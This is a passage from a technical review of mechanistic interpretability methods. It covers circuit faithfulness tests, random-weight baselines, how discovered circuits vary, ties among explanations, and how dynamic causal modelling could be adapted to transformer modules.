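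The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits that contained 30%. The first result is less remarkable than it may seem, because even a random circuit with 90% of the connections will nearly always lack something the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time. The test still rules out that researchers found these circuits by luck.

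A companion test compares the damage from removing the proposed circuit with the damage from removing a random one. Removing each of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include any connection in the network, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

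In this test, replacing the activations of either GPT-2 circuit alone did more damage than replacing those of the entire model. This can happen if the rest of the network counteracts the circuit. Suppose the circuit adds 5 to the logit difference and the rest subtracts 2, so the intact value is 3. If replacement reduces a part's contribution to zero, replacing everything lowers the difference by 3, to 0, while replacing only the circuit lowers it by 5, to −2. The pattern appeared only when Shi and colleagues took the replacements from a similar prompt with different names or years, and not when they set activations to zero, so the choice of ablation affected how important the circuit looked.

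### What the faithfulness score leaves intact

Faithfulness depends on the choice of replacement and also on which connections researchers leave alone. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the ablation method and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites these findings and then measures the effect of a choice that most studies do not discuss.

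A search algorithm may select a single connection from head A to head B. In source-level evaluation, the researcher leaves all of A's outgoing connections intact, including those the algorithm rejected. In edge-level evaluation, only the connection from A to B stays intact. On a copying task in Pythia models, the source-level method raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

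The difference is so large because a component can have hundreds of outgoing connections. The largest model in the study, with 1.4 billion parameters, has 80,581 connections, and a typical circuit kept 2.6% of them, or about 2,100. A source-level test of that circuit may restore many times that number. Such a test can support the claim that a set of components is enough for the task, but not that the listed connections are enough. A hypothesis about which modules influence which others therefore needs the edge-level test.

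### Networks with random weights

Random circuits provide a baseline within a trained network, but a method may also find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Let *T* be any measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. With *B* random networks, the p-value is

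*p* = (1 + number of random networks with *T* at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

They first tried this on probes that predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model. However, they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

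In a second experiment, the probes predicted each word's part of speech. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only the results from those layers remained significant when compared with random networks. In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, but probes on the final layers of the trained model still did better than the random baseline.

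A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" predict its sentiment well. The sentiment result therefore does not show that the original probes' findings were spurious. The comparison shows how much training added to what a probe could already decode from the words.

The test is also weak because it uses only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant only if it beats every random network. If one random network does as well, the p-value rises to 0.095. Correcting for the 12 layers in this version of BERT would require at least 239 random networks.

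Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. It is a useful first check on a wiring hypothesis, but it can't distinguish between wirings, because trained networks with a shared module, split modules or redundant modules should all beat networks that can't perform the task.

### How much discovered circuits vary

A circuit can pass these tests and still depend heavily on the researcher's choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Their main search method was EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching them one at a time. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement.

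The averages below are from an October 2025 version of the study. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits' connections, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's.

| Change between searches | Average IoU | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Draw new prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 |
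| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Resampling with replacement (the bootstrap) is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts, so the large difference between the first two rows is surprising. The datasets may have differed in size or in some other way. The third row is not directly comparable either, since the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

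The search settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven combinations of settings produced greater-than circuits with between 10 and 33 connections. Six of these circuits had nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but one of the six shared only three connections with the most typical of the seven circuits, which had 28 connections (an IoU of 0.09). Error alone therefore gives almost no basis for choosing among the six.

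Some circuits differ without being rival explanations of the model's behaviour, because none of them reproduces it. On indirect object identification, the seven circuits for the same model had between 3 and 12 connections, and each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Stability also does not guarantee that a circuit is good. When the researchers replaced the contrasting prompts with strong random noise, repeated searches in GPT-2 small agreed more closely, but the resulting circuits performed poorly.

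The circuits' instability comes only partly from the gradient estimates. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt. These effects varied widely between prompts. The search averages them to score each connection and keeps those above a cutoff, so a small change in an average near the cutoff can add or remove a connection.

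Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether such differences correspond to different computations. In their task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and it has to repeat the target. Four sets of prompts each used words from one frequency band, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth, control set mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

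The circuits for different bands differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger. These differences are not enough to show that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words, because connections found only in one band also helped the model with words from the others. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, a core of connections that appeared in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging activations between bands also gave no sign that the model represented rare and common words differently for this task.

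A control experiment makes this negative result more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the same analysis found circuits that differed in both structure and function, so the analysis can detect a real split.

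The test could still have missed a small advantage for a circuit on its own band. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not check for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

The two studies' results can be reconciled fairly well because the studies used different search methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect. In the larger models, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, compared with 2% to 15% for EAP-IG circuits of the same size. The extreme variation among the Llama circuits may therefore come partly from a search that often misses connections the task needs. But ACDC also returned different connections from run to run, even within one frequency band.

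Different searches returned mostly the same effective core with different additions. This also suggests that the redundancy does not come from two complete mechanisms that can each perform the copying task, because the searches might then have returned circuits with nothing in common. Researchers can get closer to the core by repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

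### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a language model, nobody can check every possible circuit, so it is hard to know how many others would have passed the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search for circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

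The researchers removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right answer for all the test inputs. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, requiring each gate to be consistent with the neurons that fed into it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

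One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 if neither input is 1, 0.5 if one of them is, and 0.9 if both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. Both interpretations can pass as long as the rest of the circuit remains consistent. A simpler description is that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, but the search didn't allow this because every variable had to be 0 or 1. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be partial views of the same computation.

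The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry its variables. One algorithm for XOR combines an OR gate with a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Another checks separately for "first input only" and "second input only". Across these two algorithms, the search found 159 sets of neurons and thresholds with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

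When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one match. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. This gives some hope that a network with many tasks and little spare capacity has fewer alternatives. But a much larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers could not search the earlier layers, so they don't know how many circuits the full network has. If the earlier layers have at least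 one valid circuit, it can combine with any of the 3,209.

The counts can overstate how many meaningfully different circuits there are, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. Different algorithms also passed, which is more troubling. We don't yet know whether this also happens with the modules of a large language model, but the results from Pythia show that at least the circuits are not unique there either.

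### Different data for different ties

Researchers can break some ties by collecting another kind of data. In the network that adds *x*, *y* and *z*, location *L* might play no part, hold *x* + *y*, or hold *y* + *z*. All three hypotheses predict the answer 6 on a normal run with (1, 2, 3), and additional normal runs will not distinguish them.

Ablating *L* tests the first claim, since the answer should stay at 6 if *L* plays no part. If the answer changes, the other two claims remain tied, because the network needs *L* under both. Replacing the activations at *L* with those from a run on (4, 6, 9) distinguishes them, as in the earlier example.

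This sequence of tests moves from observing the network to intervening on it to asking what would have happened with a different input. Each stage can separate hypotheses that were tied at the previous one. But all 159 matches in the XOR network had passed the last kind of test, exchanges, so even that test can still leave hypotheses tied.

One reason is that each match makes predictions only about its own neurons. If one explanation concerns neurons 1 and 2 and another concerns neurons 3 and 4, both can predict their own exchanges perfectly. A fairer comparison would require both to predict the same set of interventions, including exchanges at all four neurons together. An explanation that left out neurons 3 and 4 would then have to predict that exchanging them changes nothing, and its score would fall if the output changed.

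A tie between two circuits may also suggest a third hypothesis, that the network has redundant wiring. Suppose circuit A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does circuit B alone. Further sufficiency tests cannot break the tie between "the circuit is A" and "the circuit is B". Redundant wiring predicts that each circuit will suffice alone, so if the researcher includes it among the hypotheses, the tie counts as evidence for it. The researcher can then check it by ablating A and B together.

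### Selection when the tie remains

Repeating a test cannot distinguish between hypotheses if each possible result is equally likely under all of them. If the 85 XOR circuits had equal priors and were the only candidates, each would have a posterior probability of 1.2%, however many times the researcher repeated the test.

A stated preference can break a tie between circuits. Suppose three tied circuits have 5, 6 and 7 connections, and the prior halves for every extra connection. Their probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14% both before and after the experiment, because the data don't favour any of them. A researcher who reports the smallest circuit as the winner should say that it was chosen by the preference for small circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether simplicity is enough to settle on one explanation. In its experiments, more than one explanation was equally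 sparse, and a single extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

When two hypotheses are equally accurate, model evidence may still favour the more specific one. Researchers should therefore compute the evidence before concluding that the data cannot distinguish between them.

A posterior spread over many circuits can still answer some questions. Suppose three circuits tie, each with a probability of one third. One contains modules A and C, one contains B and C, and one contains all three. C belongs to every circuit, so its probability is 100%, while A and B each have a probability of 67%. These separate probabilities don't show that every circuit contains at least one of A and B, so a researcher should also look at combinations of modules.

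How often a repeated circuit search returns a connection isn't that connection's posterior probability, although Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest that circuits from bootstrap samples are a first approximation of a distribution over possible circuits. If connections A and B are perfect substitutes and the algorithm always tries to remove A first, every run will remove A and keep B, even though the data support both equally. Resampling the prompts wouldn't reveal this problem, but changing the order in which the algorithm tests connections would.

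### Failed tests or several correct descriptions

One view is that ties show that the current criteria fail. Someone who asks how a network computes XOR expects an answer, but "OR with NAND" and "one input only" seem to be different answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests stricter criteria for researchers who want uniqueness. For instance, they might require an explanation to account for every part of the network, and to justify leaving out a component by showing that its absence makes no difference. They could also require explanations to pass several unrelated tests.

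The other view is that one system can have several correct descriptions, just as physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or with Hamilton's. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict or control the network, and a second explanation that does so equally well is no objection to the first. However, tied circuits may agree only on the experiments already run, whereas the two formulations of mechanics agree on every possible experiment.

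Méloux and colleagues offer a way to combine the two views. A researcher first specifies the questions *q* that an explanation should answer and how often each matters, written as a distribution *μ*. The researcher also chooses the class of admissible explanations and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation *e* is the one with the lowest expected error:

*L*(*e*) = E_*q*~*μ*[*D*(true answer to *q*, answer from *e*)]

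There is no single correct choice of questions, but once the researcher has chosen, the network determines which explanations have the lowest error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, not counting differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

This makes it possible to say which ties matter. For questions only about normal runs, "the circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" may describe a redundant network equally well. But a developer who wants to remove the ability also needs to know what happens after ablating A, and the two descriptions imply different answers. Both are also wrong for that purpose, since ablating either module alone leaves the ability intact.

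## Assumptions of dynamic causal modelling that trained networks break

A search in October 2026 found no published study that fits a dynamic causal model to the modules of a trained artificial network. Neuroscientists built the method for brain recordings, and several of its assumptions fail in a transformer. A different equation is enough to fix some of these failures, but others can reverse the result of a comparison.

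### Layers and generated tokens as time

DCM uses differential equations, so activity changes continuously and regions keep influencing one another throughout the recording. According to Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011), in *Effective connectivity*, this distinguishes DCM from the wider class of models that infer hidden brain activity from measurements. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps instead. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream *x*:

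*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *f*ₗ(*x*ₗ)

This looks like one small step of a differential equation, but the function *f*ₗ is different in every layer. In the attention experiment, all 400 scans helped to estimate the same connection from V1 to V5. A connection from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 7, however, acts at only one point in the pass, so a researcher has to estimate its strength from many prompts rather than many time points. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM that learned two separate adders, fit DCM better because they reuse the same weights at every step.

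DCM's default settings also make activity fade. With the self-inhibition of −0.5 Hz that Zeidman and colleagues describe, a signal loses 39% of its strength every second. If each layer of GPT-2 small counted as one second, only 0.25% of a signal would remain after twelve layers. In the network itself, a signal stays in the residual stream until another component cancels it. A researcher who kept the default would have to add connections that don't exist to explain how late layers still read early signals.

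Generating text adds a second time dimension, the sequence of forward passes. A late layer cannot influence an early one within a single pass, but it can across passes. If a late module B makes the network output "John", an early module A receives "John" as input on the next pass. Unlike a causal graph of a single pass, DCM can represent such loops. Researchers can avoid the loop by running the network on a fixed text, because B's output then no longer determines A's input.

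The wiring may also change from one token to the next. Earlier researchers averaged over many texts to identify a fixed set of "retrieval heads", which copy information from the prompt. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the set of heads that do this changes as the model writes. When heads were used to guide a document search, choosing them by the model's current state worked better than using the fixed set. Averaging over tokens, like averaging over checkpoints, can hide heads that retrieve only at some tokens.

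Most DCM studies likewise treat connections as constant during a task. *Dynamic Effective Connectivity using Physiologically informed Dynamic Causal Model with Recurrent Units* notes that the standard equations can include changing connections only if the researcher already knows when they change. For a network, one solution is to compare wirings separately for each kind of token, such as names and verbs.

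### One number for each region

A DCM usually has few regions. *Task load modulates network interactions between bilateral fronto-parietal and cerebellar areas* (2026) gives four to six as the typical limit, because larger models take longer to fit, need more data and incur a larger complexity penalty. In *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling*, Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2010) say that some of the method's most powerful applications used only two or three regions.

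Each region also has a single summary signal, usually the first principal component of the measurements inside it, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variance. This component can capture changes that a plain average would miss, such as half of the region becoming more active while the other half becomes less active by the same amount.

One number is a much less adequate summary of a transformer module. Even a single attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position in the text. Suppose module A carries two independent signals in different directions. The first has a standard deviation of 3 and no effect on module B. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and completely determines B. The first principal component follows the larger signal, which accounts for 90% of the variance, so a model based on it would find no influence of A on B.

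Representing module A's activity as a single number can also hide the fact that two tasks use different signals within it. Suppose task X uses one direction in A's activity and task Y uses another. If the directions are perpendicular, removing X's direction would harm X and leave Y intact. But the directions may overlap, which lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. If their cosine is 0.3, removing X's direction also removes 9% of Y's signal, and the experimenter might mistake this small loss for a shared function.

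### Connections that depend on the prompt

In the standard DCM equation, an experimental condition such as attention can strengthen or weaken a connection, but activity in one region cannot change the connection between two others. *Effective connectivity between superior temporal gyrus and Heschl’s gyrus* used an extended version that allows this:

d*x*/d*t* = (*A* + Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*D*ⱼ)*x* + *Cu*

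The new matrix *D*ⱼ describes how activity in region *j* changes each connection. With five regions, the *D* matrices have 125 entries in total, so the researcher needs strong hypotheses about which are zero.

Attention heads change connections in this way all the time. A head gives each earlier position a score *s*, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the information *v* from those positions in proportion to the weights:

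weightᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), output = Σᵢ weightᵢ *v*ᵢ

The attention scores depend on the network's own activations. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) therefore describes a transformer as a set of small networks in which the outputs of some become the weights of others. The number of these generated weights grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while the number of trained weights stays the same. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) recommends analysing the connections built for a particular prompt as well as the model's fixed structure.

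The extended DCM equation can only approximate this process, because it makes connection strength change linearly. Suppose a head assigns weights to two earlier words, and the second has a score of 0 and carries no information. The table compares the first word's true weight with the best linear approximation around a score of 0.

| Score of the first word | True weight | Straight-line approximation |
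|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The approximation has the wrong sign when the score is −3. The simpler standard equation would work well if the score were always 3 on task X and always −3 on task Y, because the researcher could estimate one strength for each task. If both scores were equally common on both tasks, the estimate would be about 0.5 for each task, which is wrong for every prompt.

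Attention can also make two modules look serial when neither feeds the other. Suppose module A sets the attention score to 3 and module B supplies a value of 2, so the head's output is 1.9. Ablating A changes the score to 0 and reduces the output by 48%. Ablating B, or both modules, removes the whole output. The interaction index *I* is 100 − 48 − 100 = −48, about halfway to the value for serial wiring. Recording B while ablating A would show that B does not change.

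In a network, however, researchers can record the attention weights rather than infer them. Once the model includes these weights, the head's output depends linearly on the information from each position. Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and change only the information, or hold the information fixed and change only the weights, as Merullo and colleagues did when they forced heads to attend to the wrong colours.

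### Choosing the modules

Neuroscientists can define regions using anatomical atlases and scans that show which areas respond to a task. Trained neural networks have no such natural boundaries. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) notes that apparent circuits often have neither a single clear function nor a clear boundary with the rest of the network.

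Different selection methods can therefore give different modules. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared algorithms for finding the attention heads that most influence gender bias in GPT-2 small. The heads its new algorithm chose had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.64 with those from a greedy search and 0.44 with those from a top-k ranking. If the sets were equal in size, the new algorithm's set shared about 78% of its heads with the greedy set and 61% with the top-k set.

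An intervention site that works in one model may also fail in another. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) tested where to subtract a signal to make a model's output less toxic. In GPT-2, subtracting at the input to the attention layers worked best, removing 2.2 times as much toxicity as an earlier method that targeted single heads. In a model with 8 billion parameters, subtracting at the same site had almost no effect, and the output of the MLP layers worked best, removing 3.1 times as much toxicity as the earlier method.

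This freedom creates a problem for model evidence, which can only compare hypotheses about the same data. Stephan and colleagues warn that researchers cannot use it to compare fMRI models that include different regions, because each model predicts only the signals from its own regions. Suppose one hypothesis about a network has two modules and another has three, and the researcher records one number per module on 100 prompts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the second hypothesis scores about 142 log units lower even when both are correct, only because it predicts 100 more numbers.

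EEG studies don't have this problem, since every model has to predict the same data, the voltages on the scalp, however many brain regions it includes. Similarly, every hypothesis about a network can be required to predict the same set of output scores, measured after the same interventions. But if one hypothesis groups heads 1 and 2 into a module and another groups heads 1 and 3, each must also predict the result of ablating only part of its module. Each therefore needs a rule for partial ablations, such as that the heads' effects add up.

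Stephan and colleagues don't consider it circular to use the same scans to select regions and compare their connections, because the comparison doesn't test whether the regions respond to the task. But a wiring hypothesis about a trained network often includes the claim that a module serves a particular task. If a researcher selects module A because ablating it harms performance on task X, that result isn't independent evidence that A serves X. Researchers can avoid this circularity by selecting modules on one set of prompts and comparing wirings on another.

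### Priors without physiology

Some of DCM's priors, such as the limit on self-inhibition, come from knowledge of the brain. Researchers can also base priors on scans of the brain's physical tracts. If a tract between two regions probably exists, they give that connection a wider prior, which makes a strong influence more plausible. Stephan and colleagues report that this can improve the model evidence.

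Researchers have no comparable knowledge of how strong a connection between two modules in a network should be, and even the units are arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that an attention head has one matrix that extracts information and another that writes it to the residual stream, but only their product affects the network's output. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 therefore changes the numbers that a researcher records between the two matrices without changing the network's output.

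Suppose the connection from those numbers to the output has a strength of 0.5 before this change and 0.05 afterwards. With plenty of data and DCM's default prior standard deviation of 0.125, the log evidence for the connection rises by about 5.6. This multiplies the Bayes factor by 275, although the network behaves the same. Rescaling every recorded signal to a standard deviation of 1 before the analysis prevents this.

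The weights might still help set priors, as brain tracts do. Wang's coefficients for GPT-2 small, which measure how well one component's output matches another's input, could determine the width of each connection's prior. A researcher would have to test whether this improves the model evidence, because a strong match shows only that a connection is possible.

### An omitted module

When choosing regions for a DCM, researchers can often leave out a region that only relays a signal. If A influences B through a relay, an arrow from A to B still describes a real, though indirect, influence. Leaving out a common source of A and B is more serious, because it can create an arrow between them where there is no influence.

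Suppose module C measures how formal a text is and writes the result to the residual stream. Modules A and B both read it, but A has no influence on B. C's activation has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The activations of A and B each equal C's plus a separate part that comes from other features of the prompt and has a standard deviation of 0.5.

A researcher who records only A and B on 100 prompts will find a correlation of about 0.8. Under the BIC approximation, the log Bayes factor for an arrow from A to B is about 49, which is overwhelming support for a connection that doesn't exist. More prompts would strengthen that support. If the researcher also records C and includes it in the model, A no longer helps to predict B, and the log Bayes factor averages about −1.8, or about six to one against the arrow.

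The same error occurs in simulations of brain signals. In *Measuring directed functional connectivity using non-parametric directionality analysis*, two methods related to Granger causality wrongly detected an influence between signals that received the same input at different times. Versions that accounted for the shared input avoided the error, but they could do so only because the researchers had recorded that input.

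DCM can reduce the problem by including known causes as inputs. Stephan and colleagues suggest replacing a part of the brain that the model leaves out with inputs that imitate its effects. In the example, the researcher could rate the formality of each text and use the rating as an input to both A and B. But this requires knowing that formality matters. In GPT-2 small, a head in the fifth layer and another in the eighth could share input from any of 48 earlier heads and four MLP layers, as well as from the words themselves.

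Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either, because A's activation is an exact function of its input from the residual stream. If the causal model includes all of that input, A has no remaining variation of its own, so the recordings can't show whether B responds to A or to A's input.

The researcher can settle whether A influences B by raising A by 1 and rerunning the same prompts. B stays exactly the same, which shows that A does not influence it, even if nobody has thought of C. If B had changed, the influence could still have passed through an omitted relay, which the researcher could test by holding the suspected relay at its normal value and raising A again.

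### What becomes easier

Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, so they don't need DCM's model of the blood response or its uncertain constants. In brain studies, even simplifying that model helps. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026) used a simpler model of the scanner signal, which made it possible to derive conditions that guarantee the data can determine the parameters.

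The larger advantage is control. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues distinguish the idea that causes come before their effects from the idea that changing a cause changes its effects. Researchers can test the second idea directly in a network by setting any component, then resetting it and rerunning the prompt from exactly the same starting point, whereas neuroscientists can't reset a brain this way.

The dynamic part of DCM is less important for trained networks, because layer order and direct interventions already show most directions of influence within a forward pass.

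### Adaptations that researchers have tried

DCM-RNN is a tool for analysing brain data, although its name could suggest that it applies DCM to trained networks. It rewrites DCM as a recurrent neural network so that researchers can estimate brain connections with the algorithms that train artificial networks. Its project page, *dcm rnn*, describes building the network from DCM's biological equations, rather than taking a standard network and assigning biological meaning to its parts afterwards. DCM-RNN shows that DCM can work in discrete steps, but not that it can identify the modules of a trained network.

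Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, came closer to treating layers as steps in time. They replaced all the activations in one layer with independent random values and measured how much information about those values reached the next layer, which they call effective information. They also measured each connection separately, added up the results and subtracted the effective information. The difference, which they call degeneracy, is the information lost because connections overlap.

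For example, suppose neurons A and B are each randomly 0 or 1, and neuron C adds them. Each connection alone would transmit 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. Together they transmit only 1.5 bits, because when the sum is 1, either neuron could have been the active one. The degeneracy is the difference, 0.5 bits. Despite its name, it doesn't mean that A and B can replace each other.

Marrow and colleagues applied the method to small networks that classified flowers or simplified handwritten digits. Effective information changed most when the networks were learning fastest. When they added redundant layers to a digit network, the measures for those layers changed little during training. They also found that a very large weight can transmit little information, because it pushes the receiving neuron to its maximum or minimum almost regardless of the input.

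The method measures what one layer can transmit to the next, but it doesn't compare wiring hypotheses. Random values also create combinations of activations that may never occur on a real task. Marrow and colleagues chose them because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the data, whereas a module's function depends on the task. The number of samples required is another obstacle. They used 10 million for a digit network with 25 inputs and hidden layers of six neurons, and they warn that wider layers may need many more.

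Researchers have also tried parts of two other adaptations. Distributed alignment search finds directions that carry a particular variable, and these could serve as the nodes of a wiring. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the effects of different doses, which gives a simple surrogate model based on interventions. Neither study then compared complete wirings by model evidence.

### Adaptations that remain proposals

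A complete version could give each module *k* a summary value *m*ₖ and an equation for how it depends on earlier modules:

*m*ₖ = *c*ₖ + Σᵢ *w*ₖᵢ*m*ᵢ + error, for every module *i* before *k*

Here *c*ₖ is a constant and *w*ₖᵢ is the strength of the arrow from *i* to *k*. Each wiring hypothesis would fix some of these strengths at zero, as in DCM. When the researcher sets a module to a chosen value, that value replaces the module's equation. Another equation of the same kind would predict the score on each task. For attention heads, the model would also need to multiply the incoming information by the recorded attention weights.

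Fitting a model to a mix of ordinary runs and interventions can give misleading estimates. In the example with the omitted module C, the estimated influence of A on B is 0.8 from ordinary runs but zero from interventions. If half the data came from each and A varied equally in both, a simple fit would estimate 0.4, which matches neither. The model could account for the common source of A and B by allowing their errors to be correlated. It is simpler to fit only the change in B between an ordinary run and an intervention on the same prompt, because C's contribution cancels out.

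The choice of nodes is less settled. Because a flexible search can make a wrong hypothesis look good, it would be safer to fix the directions first and use them for every hypothesis. A possible starting point is Bushnaq and colleagues' Interaction Basis, which describes activations after removing some directions the network doesn't use. They also propose a measure for finding modules, based on a heuristic argument that modular networks allow more weight changes that leave behaviour the same.

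Before applying such a method to a language model, researchers could test it on the small compiled transformers whose circuits Shi and colleagues knew exactly. The test should include hypotheses that omit a relevant module, because a method that works only when every relevant module is included would be unreliable in a larger network.

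## Noise and sample size in a deterministic network

A likelihood needs some source of variation, because a hypothesis without one gives zero probability to every result it doesn't predict exactly. In the fMRI model that Zeidman and colleagues describe, some of the noise comes from the instrument, such as thermal changes in the scanner. A trained network has no such noise. Repeating an ablation on the same prompt gives the same drop, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

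### What the noise term contains

Méloux and colleagues treat a network as a set of deterministic functions applied to inputs drawn from a distribution. All the randomness in the recorded activations then comes from the choice of inputs. For an ablation of A, the drop on prompt *i* is

*d*ᵢ = *a* + *e*ᵢ

where *a* is the single effect that the hypothesis gives to A. The residual *e*ᵢ is not a measurement error. It is the amount by which A matters more or less on this prompt than on average, for reasons that the hypothesis leaves out.

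Suppose that ablating A lowers the logit difference by 1.5 on every prompt with a rare name and raises it by 0.5 on every prompt with a common one. If half the prompts have rare names and half have common ones, the drops have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the running example. A hypothesis that accounted for the name's frequency would predict every drop exactly, with no noise term. The noise level *σ* therefore depends on the hypothesis and the choice of prompts as well as on the network.

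The value of *σ* has a large effect on the evidence. With 100 prompts and an average drop of 0.5, the log Bayes factor for an effect of A is 9.5, but it would be 0.8 if *σ* were 2 and 46 if *σ* were 0.5. A researcher can lower *σ* just by choosing more uniform prompts, although the result then applies to a narrower range of text.

Averages can also hide a module's role. If ablating A lowers the score by 1 on half of 100 prompts and raises it by 1 on the other half, the average drop is zero and the evidence favours "no effect" by 20 to 1, even though A changes the score on every prompt. In a deterministic network, ablating a module that has no effect produces a drop of exactly zero each time, so a single nonzero drop (beyond rounding error) refutes the claim that A has no effect. The statistical model tests the weaker claim that A's effects average to zero. Plotting the individual drops shows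 whether A has no effect or has effects that cancel out.

### From one prompt to a hundred

When the experimenter measured each ablation on one prompt, "B only" beat "both" as an account of task Y by about two to one. The next table shows the same comparison with more prompts. The average drops stay at 0.5 for A and 3 for B, *σ* stays at 1, and the prior standard deviation stays at 2. The gain and penalty are for adding an effect of A.

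| Prompts per ablation | Gain in fit | Penalty | ln BF, both against B only | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 | 2 to 1 for B only |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.86 | −0.64 | 2 to 1 for B only |
| 100 | 12.47 | 3.00 | 9.47 | 13,000 to 1 for both |
| 1,000 | 124.97 | 4.15 | 120.82 | 3 × 10⁵² to 1 for both |

The preferred hypothesis changes at 18 prompts. The arithmetic is correct, since ablating A does lower the score on Y by 0.5 on average. But "B only" requires A's average effect to be exactly zero, which is true of almost no component in a transformer, because every head and neuron adds something to the residual stream.

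With enough prompts, even a trivial effect becomes decisive. An average drop of 0.5 needs about 45 prompts to reach odds of 20 to 1 against "B only". A drop of 0.1 needs about 1,470, and a drop of 0.01 needs about 196,000, which is feasible to run on a small model. Suppose A mainly serves task X, but ablating it also lowers the logit difference on task Y from 5 to 4.99. The split hypothesis will eventually lose to one in which A serves both tasks. A researcher who kept adding prompts would conclude that almost every module serves almost every pair of tasks.

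### Keeping small effects in proportion

One remedy is to replace "no effect" with "an effect too small to matter" and to set the limit before the experiment. The limit should depend on the purpose, so a developer who wants to remove X and can accept a loss of up to 1 on Y would set it at 1. Under the hypothesis that A has some effect, the prior probability that the effect is smaller than 1 is 38%. This rises to 69% after one prompt and to almost 100% after 100 prompts. With a limit of 0.25, the probability that the effect is below the limit is less than 1% after 100 prompts. More data now lead to the correct answer unless the effect is right at the limit.

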